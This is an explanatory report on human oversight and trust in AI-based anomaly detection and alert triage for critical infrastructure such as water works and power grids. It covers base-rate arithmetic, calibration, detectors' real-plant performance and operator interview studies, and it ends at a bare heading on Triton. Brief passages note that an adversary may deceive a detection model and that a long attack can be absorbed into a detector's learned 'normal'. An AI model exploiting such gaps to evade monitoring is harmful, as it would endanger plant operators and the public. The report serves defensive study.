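# Trust and human oversight of AI-driven security decisions in critical infrastructure

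## Which security decisions does AI make in critical infrastructure, and who oversees them?

Critical infrastructure means the services a society cannot do without for long, such as electricity, drinking water, transport and communications. Computers run most of their physical equipment, and attackers can reach many of those computers over a network. Infrastructure owners, the organisations that own or run these services, use software to watch for attacks, and a growing share of it contains AI. Some products learn what normal operation looks like and raise an alarm when readings depart from it, which may indicate an attack or a fault. Others sort the alarms, collect evidence about them, suggest a response, or carry one out.

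Two groups of people oversee this software. Operators run the physical process, such as pumps, valves, breakers or signals, from a control room. Analysts work in a security operations centre (SOC), the team that watches an organisation's systems for attacks and responds to them. An operator knows the pump that a password gives access to. An analyst may never have seen that pump, but knows what a stolen password looks like in a log.

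### How operational technology differs from office computing

Operational technology (OT) consists of the computers, controllers and sensors that run a physical process, such as a power plant or a water works. Information technology (IT) handles email, billing and documents. The same security measure can do far more harm in OT than in IT.

The most obvious difference between critical infrastructure and an office network is the risk of physical harm. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and eight partner agencies, reserves the word "safety" for harm to people and property, and uses "security" for the protection of information and the systems that hold it. An office network mostly has security problems, while a network that runs a dam, treats wastewater or directs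 traffic has safety problems too. *Load-Bearing* (Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky, 2026), a paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, notes that if an AI model fails at a bank, a customer may get a needless fraud alert, whereas a failed AI-enabled control system at a utility could cut off power or water.

OT also runs day and night, so engineers at a water works may wait months for a planned outage before they install a security update on a controller. The equipment lasts for decades, so much of it predates modern security. Many old controllers accept commands from any machine that can reach them, and some crash when a security scanner probes them.

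Safety, stability and legacy technology limit visibility in OT, according to SANS, a security training organisation. Dragos, which sells OT monitoring and so has a commercial interest in the figure, estimates that less than 10% of OT networks worldwide have any network monitoring, according to SecureWorld's *OT/ICS Report*. Even if the true share were three times as high, most OT networks would have no network alarms for an AI system to sort. In 30% of the incidents that Dragos worked on in 2025, the investigation began with a hunch, and in most cases nobody had recorded the data that could confirm an attack.

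An unneeded shutdown can do more harm in critical infrastructure than in an office. If a SOC wrongly disconnects an office laptop, one employee loses an afternoon of work, but if it wrongly disconnects the machine that controls a pumping station, pressure in the water mains can fall and let dirty groundwater seep in through leaks. The utility may then have to tell a whole district to boil its water, even though there was no attacker. CISA and its partners list alarm errors among the risks of AI in OT because they can cause needless downtime or safety incidents and distract operators, who then make further mistakes.

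Engineers commonly describe the layout of such a site with the Purdue model, a stack of numbered levels. Level 0 holds the sensors and the devices that move things. Level 1 holds the controllers, small industrial computers that each regulate one piece of the process. Level 2 holds the supervisory systems that operators use to watch and command the process. Level 3 covers the whole site and includes the historian, a database of past readings. Levels 4 and 5 are the business networks. According to the same guidance, predictive models typically work at levels 0 to 3, and large language models (the technology behind chatbots) at levels 4 and 5, potentially on data that the owner has exported from the OT network. A language model at a utility therefore usually reads a copy of the plant's data, several levels away from the physical equipment. This separation is not guaranteed, because the guidance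 also places autonomous defence of both IT and OT systems at the business levels.

### The path of one alarm

At two in the morning, an intruder might use a maintenance contractor's password to log in to a water utility's engineering workstation, a computer that can reprogram controllers. The intruder could then raise the target value for the pump that doses chlorine. This would leave traces in both the chlorine reading, which would start to climb, and the network logs, which would show an odd login followed by a command.

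Detection is the first of these decisions and the one where AI has the longest record. An anomaly detector learns the normal pattern of readings such as chlorine, flow and pump speed from earlier months, and raises an alarm when new readings depart from it. *Adoption of AI in the Utility T&D Sector* (Stewart, Yockey and colleagues, 2025), an Idaho National Laboratory white paper on electricity transmission and distribution, describes three ways to build such a model. Engineers can train it on unlabelled data to flag whatever looks unusual, train it on labelled examples of past faults if they have enough of them, or build in the laws of physics so that it flags only readings that violate expected physical behaviour. A model trained on unlabelled data can catch an attack that nobody has seen before, but it will also flag a squirrel on a power line. At the water works, a failing sensor or a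 change in the river water could produce much the same alarm as the intruder.

The alarm then joins a queue in the SOC, where other AI products process it. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026) divides this work into filtering, ranking, correlation and help from language models. A filter either passes or suppresses each alarm. If it suppresses the chlorine alarm, no analyst sees it that night. Suppressing an alarm is a security decision, but it is easy to overlook because nothing visible happens. A ranking model orders the remaining alarms, and a busy team may not get to those near the bottom of the list.

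If the alarm ranks high, it goes to the SOC's analysts, who commonly work in tiers. Tier 1 takes the first look, tier 2 investigates, and tier 3 handles forensics and searches for attackers who haven't triggered an alarm. Correlation software can join the login, the command and the chlorine reading into a single incident if the utility sends both its IT logs and OT data to the SOC. A language model can summarise the incident and answer the analyst's questions about it.

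It can also draft a response that disables the contractor's account, disconnects the workstation, and switches the dosing pump to manual control. The analyst can disable the account without help, but has to telephone the control room about the pump because the operator is responsible for it. The operator has evidence that the software lacks. A colleague can test a water sample, or someone may remember that the day shift changed the dose on purpose.

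In some SOCs, software carries out part of the response, such as locking an account or isolating a machine, without waiting for a person. This automated response could take effect within seconds of a suspicious login. Safety systems in the plant itself have long shut equipment down automatically when a reading crosses a fixed limit, but they follow rules that engineers wrote and tested beforehand. An AI system that responds to a suspected attack acts on an inference, which may be wrong.

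### Who can stop a decision

With a human in the loop, the system acts only after a person approves. For example, the software proposes locking the contractor's account, and the account stays open until the analyst agrees. With a human on the loop, the system acts without waiting for approval, but a person can stop or reverse the action. In the same example, the software locks the account at once, and the analyst can unlock it. Reversal works well for accounts but less well for a burst main or a spoiled batch of water, which is one reason to discuss separately what to automate.

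The suppressed alarm fits neither description, because nobody approved the suppression and nobody can reverse a decision they don't know about unless the SOC samples the alarms its filter discarded. A utility can truthfully report that a person approves every response even though a model decides which incidents reach that person.

Some oversight also happens long before an alarm, when someone chooses and tunes the model. Large utilities can test several tools in their own laboratories, but Stewart and colleagues note that small ones often buy finished products and lack the bargaining power to make a supplier change them. The staff on shift may then be supervising a detector whose settings neither they nor their employer chose. Pendleton and colleagues expect human involvement to shrink further as AI gradually displaces labour and leaves people fewer chances to intervene or reverse course.

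### Trust and reliance

An operator who has the power to reject a system's output may not use that power well. Trust is a person's expectation that the system will be right, and reliance is whether the person follows its output. The two don't always match. An operator who has little trust in a detector may still follow it because the procedure requires it, and one who trusts it highly may hesitate because a shutdown is so expensive.

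Over-reliance means following the system when it is wrong. Under-reliance means rejecting it when it is right. The chlorine alarm gives four possible outcomes:

| | The operator follows the alarm | The operator rejects the alarm |
|---|---|---|
| **The system is right** (an attack is under way) | Correct reliance: the operator stops the dosing pump in time | Under-reliance: the operator blames a bad sensor, and the overdose continues |
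| **The system is wrong** (there is no attack) | Over-reliance: the operator stops a healthy process | Correct rejection: the operator tests a sample and keeps the plant running |

Operators also over-rely on a detector when they treat the absence of an alert as proof that all is well, so an attack it missed goes unanswered. CISA and its partners warn that operators can miss safety-critical information because the AI missed it. They also warn that people who rely on the system for years can lose the skill to run the equipment by hand.

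Calibrated trust is trust that matches how reliable the system is in the situation at hand. A detector that performs well in a dry summer may do badly after a storm, or after engineers replace a pump and the normal readings change. People with calibrated trust can still make mistakes. If nine in ten alarms of a certain type are real, an operator who expects exactly that and acts on all ten will still over-rely once. A single bad outcome is therefore weak evidence about whether a person's trust was sensible.

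### How far adoption has gone

Nobody has a full count of AI uses in critical infrastructure, and regulators have begun to ask for one. Utility Dive's *Trendline on AI in the Power Sector* reports that in September 2026 the New York Public Service Commission ordered the state's utilities to file a complete inventory of their AI uses, writing that the "actual extent and scope" of these systems remains unclear. The uses already on record are mundane, and none involves decisions about cyberattacks. National Grid uses AI to help free up connection capacity for large customers, the New York Power Authority uses it to analyse drone images of vegetation, and Con Edison uses it in customer service, inspection and mapping.

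Reports from elsewhere in the United States are similar. *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI* (Wilden, 2026) describes utilities that use AI to rank maintenance jobs and forecast demand, but avoid wider use because the outputs are uneven or impossible to audit. One expert told Wilden that most utilities would be unable to determine afterwards what an AI system had done and what information it had used. Federal News Network's *Energy Department leans on AI to harden the grid, military installations* (2026) reports that department officials use AI for security work before any alarm, to find weaknesses in the grid and model how critical systems depend on one another.

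The Idaho white paper, now a year old, distinguishes in more detail between AI tools in use and those still being tested. Grid operators were already using AI to monitor transmission lines, isolate faults and predict supply and demand. Many control centres also analysed data from synchrophasors, sensors that take precisely timed measurements across the grid, but machine learning to flag anomalies in those data automatically was still being explored. California's grid operator was piloting an assistant that helps staff work through outage reports. Stewart and colleagues found utilities cautious about fully autonomous control, with some exceptions. Entergy Louisiana's system, for example, reroutes power by itself and has reportedly prevented 536 outages. However, it handles equipment failures rather than attacks, in which an adversary may try to deceive the model.

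The most detailed recent figures on AI in OT security come from a commercially sponsored survey and need careful interpretation. Takepoint Research ran the survey, and two OT security vendors and the trade publication Industrial Cyber paid for it. Industrial Cyber offered early access to the results in return for completing an anonymous four-to-five-minute questionnaire, so people interested in AI were probably more likely to respond. Nozomi Networks' *Less than 8% of OT and ICS Companies Have Robust AI Deployment* (2026) reports that 87.7% of respondents were using, evaluating, piloting or planning AI for OT security, a figure that combines plans with actual use. Only 7.9% had deployed AI for more than one security function.

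AI was used more often to detect threats than to respond to them. Threat detection was the most common use (33.8%), followed by network monitoring and anomaly detection (31.5%), support for the SOC (24.5%), and incident response and triage (22.2%). Agentic AI, which makes decisions and starts actions by itself, was in production at 5.0% of respondents' organisations and in a pilot or proof of concept at another 16.2%. If people who volunteer for such a survey tend to be enthusiastic about AI, the true shares are lower.

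Field evidence is also scarce for SOCs in general, most of which protect ordinary businesses. Of the 87 core studies that Ndichu and colleagues reviewed, only a small subset tested AI in production or in the field. The rest mostly used public benchmark data or simulations, so a long list of published methods is little evidence of which tools analysts use.

Much of the remaining discussion concerns plans. OT Cyber Coalition's *The Missing Pillar of AI Security*, a November 2026 industry report based on four roundtables with nearly 70 participants, treats AI-enabled defence in OT as something for the US government to enable. Lee (2026) says in *Critical infrastructure is racing to adopt AI. Why visibility must come first* that early adopters are already moving AI into the control loop, where its output changes the physical process, and that some are exploring agents at battery, solar and wind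 farms. Lee runs Dragos and does not say how many adopters there are. Pendleton and colleagues also judge that adoption is outpacing the safeguards. The Takepoint survey is consistent with this, as only 11.9% of respondents had carried out a formal review to establish where an AI decision could directly alter the physical process, affect a safety system or interrupt the service.

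## How likely is an alarm to be a real attack?

An operator at a water plant who receives a chlorine alarm has to judge how likely it is that someone is attacking the plant. This probability is the detector's positive predictive value, the share of its alarms that are real. It depends on the detection rate (the share of attacks that set off an alarm), the false-alarm rate (the share of harmless readings that set one off), and the base rate (how common attacks are among everything the detector checks). Test results normally include only the first two, so they are not enough to calculate it. Attacks on most plants are so rare that even an accurate detector can be wrong nearly every time it raises an alarm.

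### Why rare attacks make most alarms false

Suppose a detector checks N readings and a share p of them come from attacks. If its detection rate is d, it raises N × p × d real alarms. The other N × (1 − p) readings are harmless, and at a false-alarm rate of f they produce N × (1 − p) × f false alarms. Dividing the real alarms by all alarms cancels N and leaves a form of Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence:

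positive predictive value = (p × d) / (p × d + (1 − p) × f)

If p is tiny, 1 − p is almost 1, so false alarms outnumber real ones unless f is about as tiny as p.

*The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) applied this arithmetic to computer security. It starts with a disease that affects one person in 10,000 and a medical test that is right 99% of the time for both sick and healthy people. Among 10,000 people, about one sick person and 100 healthy people test positive, so a positive result means about a 1% chance of disease. Most people guess far higher because they overlook how rare the disease is, a mistake known as the base-rate fallacy.

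Axelsson then imagined a small computer site that produces a million log records a day and suffers two intrusions, each affecting ten records. Even if the detector catches every intrusion, its false-alarm rate has to be as low as 1 in 100,000 for about 66% of alarms to be real. If it catches only 70% of intrusions at that false-alarm rate, 58% of alarms are real. If the false-alarm rate rises to 1 in 1,000, only about 2% of alarms are real, even when the detector catches every intrusion. Axelsson assumed the numbers of records and intrusions, and two intrusions a day would be a lot for a waterworks.

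In an illustrative plant, a detector checks one reading a minute, or 525,600 a year. Its false-alarm rate is 0.1%, so it raises about 526 false alarms a year. The plant suffers one attack a year, which the detector has a 90% chance of catching, so there are 0.9 real alarms a year on average. The positive predictive value, or the share of alarms that are real, is 0.9 / (0.9 + 525.6), which is about 0.17%, or one alarm in 585. This is so even though the detector classifies 99.9% of readings correctly.

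| Version of the example | False alarms a year | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|
| As described | 526 | 0.17% |
| The detector catches every attack | 526 | 0.19% |
| One attack in ten years | 526 | 0.017% |
| False-alarm rate of 0.01% | 53 | 1.7% |
| False-alarm rate of 1 in 584,000 | 0.9 | 50% |

The example treats every flagged reading as a separate alarm and every attack as a single reading. In practice, false alarms often come in runs, because a failing sensor stays broken for hours. If the owner's software merges each run into one alarm, the operator might get 50 false alarms a year instead of 526, and the share of alarms that are real attacks would rise to nearly 2%. The owner therefore can't interpret a supplier's false-alarm rate without knowing whether it applies per reading, per hour or per incident.

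By the same arithmetic, a reading without an alarm in the example has only about a one in five million chance of belonging to an attack. The chance is that low almost entirely because attacks are rare. A detector that never raised an alarm would still classify 525,599 of the 525,600 readings correctly.

### What one security operations centre recorded

SOCs rarely release their logs, but in *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, Yang, Chen and colleagues analysed more than 115 million network alerts from the SOC of the US National Center for Supercomputing Applications, collected between 2018 and 2022. The centre runs research computers rather than industrial equipment such as pumps or breakers. Its analysts faced 24,000 to 134,000 alerts a day, of which about 0.01% were linked to a true attack. Ndichu and colleagues consider this consistent with Axelsson's argument and, two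 decades after he made it, regard the low base rate as a main cause of alert fatigue.

Yang and colleagues' 0.01% figure, however, counts only attacks in which the attacker got in or did damage. At least 27% of the alerts came from attempts that failed. These alarms are also real for an analyst who wants to know whether anyone is attacking. Another 49% were benign triggers, which match a detection rule correctly but have a legitimate explanation, such as an outdated version of Java that an organisation keeps for an old system.

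A single attack can also set off many alerts. In November 2021 an intruder took over one of the centre's database servers and used it to probe other machines, which produced about 1,100 alerts. Despite their large number, the network alerts could not have revealed 4 of the 11 true attacks in the period.

### When a doubtful alarm justifies action

A 0.17% chance of attack may still be worth acting on if the attack would be disastrous and the response is cheap. Let q be the probability of an attack, given the alarm. If the operator acts and there is no attack, the owner loses C, the cost of needless action. If the operator waits and there is an attack, the owner loses L, the loss that action would have prevented. The expected cost of acting is (1 − q) × C and the expected cost of waiting is q × L. Acting is the cheaper choice when

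q > C / (C + L)

Suppose a needless shutdown costs $0.2 million and a timely shutdown during an attack prevents a loss of $20 million. Shutting down is then worthwhile only if the probability of a real attack is above a threshold of 0.2 / 20.2, or about 1%. The probability for the alarm in the example is well below that. Shutting the plant down at every alarm would cost the owner about $105 million a year in needless shutdowns and prevent an expected $18 million in damage.

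Each response has its own threshold, so the same alarm can justify one response but not another. If cutting off remote access for an hour costs $2,000 and would prevent the same loss, its threshold is about 0.01%, so an alarm with a 0.17% chance of being real would justify it.

More evidence can also justify the shutdown. Before any check, the odds that the alarm is real are 0.9 to 525.6, or about 1 to 584. The operator asks a colleague to test a water sample, and a bad result is ten times as likely in an attack as in a false alarm. A bad result therefore raises the odds to about 1 to 58, a probability of about 1.7%, which is above the 1% threshold. Any result more than about six times as likely in an attack as in a false alarm would also cross the threshold.

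The rule still causes many needless shutdowns. If the sample comes back bad in 90% of attacks and 9% of false alarms, the operator will stop the plant about 48 times a year, about 47 of them when there is no attack. The needless shutdowns cost about $9.5 million, while shutdowns during real attacks prevent about $16 million in expected losses. The policy therefore saves money, but probably few managers would tolerate it. The result also depends heavily on guesses about money. If a shutdown prevents only $10 million of damage, perhaps because the operator spent an hour waiting for the sample, the threshold rises to about 2% and the same evidence no longer justifies a shutdown. Deaths and illness are also hard to include in L.

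The tenfold multiplication is valid only if the check is independent, meaning that whatever caused a false alarm does not also make the check come out positive. Testing a water sample by hand can reveal a broken chlorine sensor. A second model that reads the same sensor will probably repeat the first model's mistake, so its agreement adds almost no evidence of an attack.

*HydroJEV* (Mu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested a second check on simulated water networks. Jev, a fast commercial model, estimated whether an alarm came from a cyberattack, a physical fault, a normal but unusual event, or a faulty sensor. The system accepted "normal event" or "faulty sensor" only if a set of hand-written rules gave the same answer, and sent all other cases to a slower language model. On fresh test sets, the system handled 35–38% of cases without the language model and without loss of accuracy. However,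 Jev and the rules used the same summary of the plant's data, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between a model and a water sample.

### What a confidence score means

Many detection models attach a confidence score to each alarm. Comparing that score directly with the cost threshold is sound only if the score is calibrated, which means, for example, that about 90% of alarms with a score of 0.9 turn out to be real. Engineers can check this with a reliability diagram, which groups past cases by score and plots the share of real attacks in each group. If the scores run too high or too low, engineers can fit a correction to past cases whose true cause they know.

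A model can score nearly every attack higher than nearly every harmless reading and still be so poorly calibrated that its scores are useless as probabilities. The ranking helps an analyst decide which alarm to open first, but an operator deciding whether to shut down a pump needs to know how likely the alarm is to be a real attack.

Scores can lose calibration simply because attacks are rarer in use than in training. Suppose half of a model's training examples were attacks, and its scores were accurate for that mixture. A score of 0.9 then means that the evidence is nine times as likely during an attack as during normal operation. In the example plant, where one reading in 525,600 comes from an attack, the same evidence implies an attack probability of about 0.0017%.

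The model Jev favoured some answers regardless of the case, so Mu and colleagues divided each of its probabilities by the average it gave to that answer over 40 cases. This correction needs no confirmed attacks, of which utilities have very few, but it removes only the model's own bias. Mu and colleagues instructed Jev to treat the four causes as equally likely and tested it on equal numbers of each, whereas a real utility sees far more faulty sensors than intruders. An owner would have to supply the plant's own base rates before using the output as a probability.

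Unfamiliar kinds of attack are harder to correct for. In *Escalate or Close*, Kisielewicz, Kędziora and Nguyen (2026) trained detectors on several families of website attacks, then tested them on a family left out of the training data. One of the omitted families was path traversal, in which a request tricks a web server into returning files from outside the permitted folder. Across ten training runs, a detector built on the language model ModernBERT gave 37% to 60% of these requests a probability below 0.05 of being attacks. When the training data included path traversal, the same kind of detector passed nearly all of the same requests on for closer examination. This evidence comes from office-style IT, but OT has even fewer past attacks to train on. Kisielewicz and colleagues also cite earlier work by Liu, which found that a low average calibration error can hide attacks that a model confidently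 labels safe. Attacks are such a small share of the cases that errors on them barely change the average.

### Linking confidence to the cost of a mistake

Even with a calibrated score, an analyst must decide what to do. An analyst who sees "30% likely to be malicious" may close the alarm because 30% sounds low, although a missed attack might cost a hundred times as much as an investigation. In *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage*, Chowdhury and Tanvir (2026) propose showing a calibrated probability, a coarse uncertainty label, and a recommendation together on the screen. The recommendation depends on the threshold C / (C + L), where C is the cost of a false alarm and L is the cost of a missed attack. They set L at ten times C, which gives a threshold of 1/11, or about 9.1%, so the software recommends escalating an alarm with a 10% chance of being real.

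The test used UNSW-NB15, a public dataset of network traffic with labelled attacks, and two standard models, logistic regression (which adds up weighted inputs) and a random forest (which combines many decision trees). It compared three fixed rules. The baseline escalated anything with a raw score of at least 0.5. A "misaligned" rule, meant to imitate analysts who wait for high confidence, required a raw score of 0.7. The "aligned" rule used calibrated scores and the 0.0909 threshold.

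| Model | Rule | Missed attacks | False alarms | Total cost (10 per miss, 1 per false alarm) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | Baseline | 23,693 | 12,959 | 249,889 |
| Logistic regression | Misaligned | 32,490 | 9,285 | 334,185 |
| Logistic regression | Aligned | 2,286 | 20,396 | 43,256 |
| Random forest | Baseline | 27,400 | 12,034 | 286,034 |
| Random forest | Misaligned | 27,509 | 7,681 | 282,771 |
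| Random forest | Aligned | 77 | 18,007 | 18,777 |

The aligned rule cut the total cost about sixfold for logistic regression and fifteenfold for the random forest, but produced 50% to 57% more false alarms than the baseline. The advantage persisted when Chowdhury and Tanvir varied the cost ratio between 5:1 and 20:1. It is unclear how much of the gain came from calibration, because the aligned rule also used a far lower threshold, which would normally reduce misses on its own. The uncertainty label did not affect these figures because it escalated scores between 0.45 and 0.55, which the 0.0909 threshold already escalates.

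The evaluation used only simulated analysts, who followed the rules exactly. A study with 40 people is still only planned, so nobody has yet shown that real analysts make better decisions with this screen. The benchmark also contains tens of thousands of attacks, whereas attacks at the example plant are rare. At that plant's base rate, evidence would have to be over 50,000 times more likely in an attack than otherwise to raise a calibrated score to the threshold of 0.0909. A utility that used the method with calibrated probabilities might find that almost no single alarm reached the threshold, and would have to combine several sources of evidence or choose cheaper responses.

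### Whether test results hold in a real plant

These calculations treat the detection rate and false-alarm rate as known. In practice, engineers estimate them on one set of data and then use the detector on another, where the estimates can be badly wrong.

In *Where Does Detection Fail?*, Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026) tested five anomaly detectors on recordings from SWaT, a small working water-treatment plant built for security research. They scored how far each detector's errors departed from normal and set a threshold that 99% of the normal training readings stayed below. Each detector should then have flagged about 1% of later normal readings. One flagged 1.3%, but the other four flagged 78.3% to 80.3%. At those higher rates, the example plant would have more than 400,000 false alarms a year.

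Three of those four detectors still ranked attacks fairly well, scoring a randomly chosen attack reading above a randomly chosen normal one more than 80% of the time, but the alarm threshold was useless. Shi and colleagues found that updating the definition of normal with recent data helped some combinations of detector and plant and harmed others. If an attack lasts long enough, the update can cause the detector to treat it as normal.

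Ordinary changes in equipment can have a similar effect. Lenz, Raab and colleagues (2026), in *On the Challenges of Holistic Intrusion Detection in ICS*, simulated an industrial network and replaced its cables with a wireless link. With heavy interference, the average gap between messages on one link stayed at about 46 milliseconds, but the gaps varied more, with their standard deviation rising from 0.37 to 1.47 milliseconds. Detectors that rely on regular timing of messages between machines cannot distinguish a noisy radio channel from an attack. Lenz and colleagues also tried a large language model as a detector on the SWaT data, and it raised alarms almost constantly for most parts of the plant.

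*Adversarial Process Disturbances at a Deployable Alarm Budget* (Blakely, 2026) provides the most direct comparison of simulated and real conditions. Blakely tested 11 detectors on a simulated chemical works with 53 data channels and a real test facility, which circulates liquid sodium, with 143. The same kinds of artificial disturbance stood in for attacks in both settings. Blakely fixed the false-alarm rate in advance at 0.1% of readings, then measured the share of disturbed readings each detector flagged. With a reading every 30 seconds, that rate allows about three false alarms a day, while a 1% rate would allow about 29.

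The detectors belong to four families. Classical detectors use long-established statistics, neural detectors use neural networks, dependency detectors model which channels normally move together, and causal detectors model which channels cause changes in others. The table covers the seven disturbances that both facilities allowed, at the second of four severity levels. For each disturbance, it uses the best detector in each family.

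| Family | Median share of disturbed readings flagged, simulator | Same, real plant | Disturbances with at least 80% flagged, simulator | Same, real plant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classical | 100% | 100% | 6 of 7 | 5 of 7 |
| Neural | 41% | 1% | 2 of 7 | 0 of 7 |
| Dependency | 95% | 2% | 5 of 7 | 1 of 7 |
| Causal | 100% | 9% | 6 of 7 | 1 of 7 |

The classical family mostly performed as well as before, although its best result on one disturbance fell from 100% to 6%. The neural family never flagged more than 12% of the disturbed readings on the real plant. Every family missed the replay of earlier readings at both facilities. When attacks are rare, the probability that an alarm is real (its positive predictive value) is nearly proportional to the detection rate, so a fall in detection from 41% to 1% makes each alarm about forty times less likely to be real.

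The detectors' ranking carried over between the two facilities better than their detection rates did. At the 0.1% budget, the rank correlation was 0.65, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. About 22% of detector pairs swapped order. The correlation was positive at every budget Blakely examined, but its statistical significance depended on how the data were pooled, and Blakely claims only a positive association. A simulator may therefore help an owner shortlist detectors, but it is a poor guide to how often they will catch an attack on site.

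This comparison is too limited to establish that older statistical methods beat neural networks in general. The real plant was in steady operation in 96.4% of its recorded segments, with no startups or shutdowns, and Blakely expects that learned models could do better in a plant that changes state often. None of the detectors had settings tuned to the individual plant, and the causal ones used only 20 to 30 channels each. The two facilities also run different processes, so simulation itself may not have caused the gap. With a detection rate of 1% per reading, a detector can still catch more than 1% of attacks, because an attack that lasts for hours gives it many chances.

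Blakely set the alarm thresholds on data that the detectors had already trained on, so the false-alarm rate on new data could be higher than 0.1%, as it was for most of the detectors in the SWaT test. An owner can measure the false-alarm rate without waiting for an attack. At one reading every 30 seconds, a month of normal operation provides 86,400 readings. A detector whose rate stays at 0.1% will flag about 86 of them, and one whose rate has risen to 1% will flag about 864. The detection rate is much harder to verify on site, because measuring it requires attacks or convincing imitations of them.

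## How do operators decide whether to act on an alarm?

An operator has to decide about one alarm at a time, whereas detection and false-alarm rates describe thousands of readings. When the chlorine alarm goes off at the water works, the operator first looks for an ordinary explanation, such as maintenance work, and then compares the reading with a second source, perhaps another sensor or a water sample. If the cause is still unclear, the operator calls a colleague or sends someone to the pump. The operator then acts on the alarm, escalates it to someone with more authority or expertise, or dismisses it. Researchers have mostly studied parts of this sequence, usually by interviewing the people involved.

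### Why diagnosis is harder than detection

The most direct evidence on industrial alarms comes from *Adopting AI to Protect Industrial Control Systems* (Fung, Zeng and Bauer, 2025). The researchers held 18 semi-structured interviews with practitioners who protect industrial control systems, the controllers and supervisory computers at the core of OT, to learn why organisations rarely use AI to detect attacks on these systems even though it can do so. Their earlier poster, *Detecting, Explaining, and Managing Anomalies in Industrial Control Systems (ICS)* (2024), lists engineers, vendors and consultants among the interviewees, so some of the evidence about control rooms comes from people who supply or advise them.

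The poster divides alarm handling into three stages. Before an incident, staff set up the detection system. During an incident, they diagnose the alarm and respond. Afterwards, they use the stored alarms to improve the system, for example by changing the rules that trigger alarms. Anomaly detectors help with detection, but Fung and colleagues found that practitioners often struggled with other tasks, such as diagnosis.

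To act on an alarm, an operator needs to know what caused the abnormal readings and what would correct them. A machine-learning detector establishes that the readings are abnormal but does not identify which sensor or device an attacker manipulated, as Fung, Zeng and Bauer (2024) note in *Attributions for ML-based ICS Anomaly Detection*. At the water works, an attacker might make the chlorine sensor read too low. The controller would respond by speeding up the dosing pump, and the pump speed and chemical flow would then look abnormal too. Only the chlorine reading is false, but the operator sees three abnormal readings and has to work out which came first.

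The interviewees also described barriers to adopting AI. Many sites collect too little data for a detector to learn normal behaviour, and practitioners had little trust in vendors' technology. The poster also lists regulatory requirements and technical capability as barriers. Fung and colleagues recommend AI tools for diagnosis and other tasks beyond detection, as well as interactive pilot projects that let staff see how a model works. These proposals address the problems practitioners reported, but the interviews did not test whether a pilot would lead operators to act on more of the right alarms.

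### Who is there to decide

Sometimes nobody is available to decide whether to act on an alarm. For *Practical Barriers in Implementing Intrusion Detection Systems in Control Systems*, Storm and Hagen (2023) interviewed six security experts from Norway's electricity sector and studied 25 reports from official audits of energy utilities. The experts regarded staffing as the main barrier to using intrusion detection systems, which may or may not use AI. They mentioned a lack of round-the-clock cover, uncertainty about how to handle alarms, and a workplace with no shift schedule, where people dealt with alarms voluntarily. One expert also raised the question of how to show alarms to operators. The shortcomings in the audit reports included three cases of having no procedure for responding to security events and two of having too few people to handle them.

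Five of the ten companies that Storm and Hagen approached refused to take part, some because they feared the information would end up in an audit. The sector has about 150 companies, so the interviews cannot show how common these problems are. They do, however, reveal a weakness that a better detector would not fix. If the chlorine alarm goes to a security expert who is asleep, the water works will not act on it until morning.

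False alarms can also lead people to ignore alerts. In *How Industry Tackles Anomalies during Runtime* (2024), an interview study of industrial companies, three participants ignored emails about potential anomalies because of false alarms. Because attacks are rare at most plants, ignoring every such email would usually be harmless, which makes the habit hard to correct.

When staff suspect an attack, they may not know who has authority to act. SANS reports that teams in real incidents and exercises lose time because they are unsure who leads containment, who may isolate the control systems, and who decides to keep the process running safely.

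Besides acting on an alarm or dismissing it, operators can take a temporary measure while someone investigates. *Managing the unexpected* (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a simulated formaldehyde plant. A cooling-water system failed, and only a worker in the field could repair it. Participants in the control room had to keep the reactor from overheating or shutting down until the 18th minute, when the repair was due to be finished, while alarms flooded the screen. Most of the 92 participants were chemical engineering students, and the failure was a fault rather than an attack.

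### Telling an attack from an equipment fault

Operators deal with faults all the time and rarely, if ever, with attacks, so a fault is usually the sensible first guess. The guess matters because faults and attacks call for different responses. For *Revisiting Anomaly Detection in ICS*, Ahmed, Prakash and Zhou (2020) interviewed 19 people, including researchers at industrial test facilities, security experts, and engineers at steel and water plants. Eighteen had not adopted a way to tell attacks from faults or come across a reasonably robust algorithm for doing so.

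Participants from production plants said that maintenance staff investigate a minor fault while the process keeps running. For a serious fault, they replace the part or switch to backup equipment. An attack may lead to a shutdown of several hours. Staff who mistake a fault for an attack may therefore stop a whole plant because of one worn sensor, while staff who mistake an attack for a fault may replace a healthy sensor and leave the intruder in the network.

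Anomaly detectors give operators little help in deciding whether to act on an alarm because they respond to the effects of a problem, and an attack can have the same effects as a fault. Ahmed and colleagues show pressure readings from a water-distribution test facility in which a statistical detector could not distinguish an attack that caused a leak from a fault that resembled one.

Ahmed and colleagues suggest several kinds of evidence that could distinguish an attack from a fault. An attacker who alters a sensor's readings on their way to the controller leaves traces in the network traffic, while a worn sensor does not. The physical relationship between devices can also help. If the valve that fills a tank fails, the flow sensor's reading changes too, but a broken flow sensor does not move the valve. An attacker who wants a false flow reading to look believable therefore has to falsify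 the valve's position as well, so several devices changing together in a consistent but unexpected way may be a sign of an attack. Ahmed and colleagues also expect faults to be sudden and brief and attacks to last longer, but this is a weaker clue, since a broken sensor can stay broken for days. They propose these methods in an opinion paper and do not test them.

Network evidence is also scarce in OT. SANS found in 2025 that only about one in eight organisations could see every stage of an attack on their industrial systems, and monitoring was weakest around controllers and field devices.

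Recent attacks have made a second source of confirmation more important. Help Net Security's *What stops attackers wrecking industrial plants is knowing how* (2026) describes a group, believed to be affiliated with Iran, that has attacked controllers in US water systems, energy facilities and government sites since at least March 2026. The attackers connected to exposed controllers with the manufacturers' configuration software and didn't need a software flaw. The FBI found that they had manipulated the data on operators' displays. In such an attack, another number on the same screen is poor confirmation because the attacker may control both. A gauge on the pipe, a hand-tested sample or a phone call to someone beside the pump is much better evidence.

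### The Triton shutdowns

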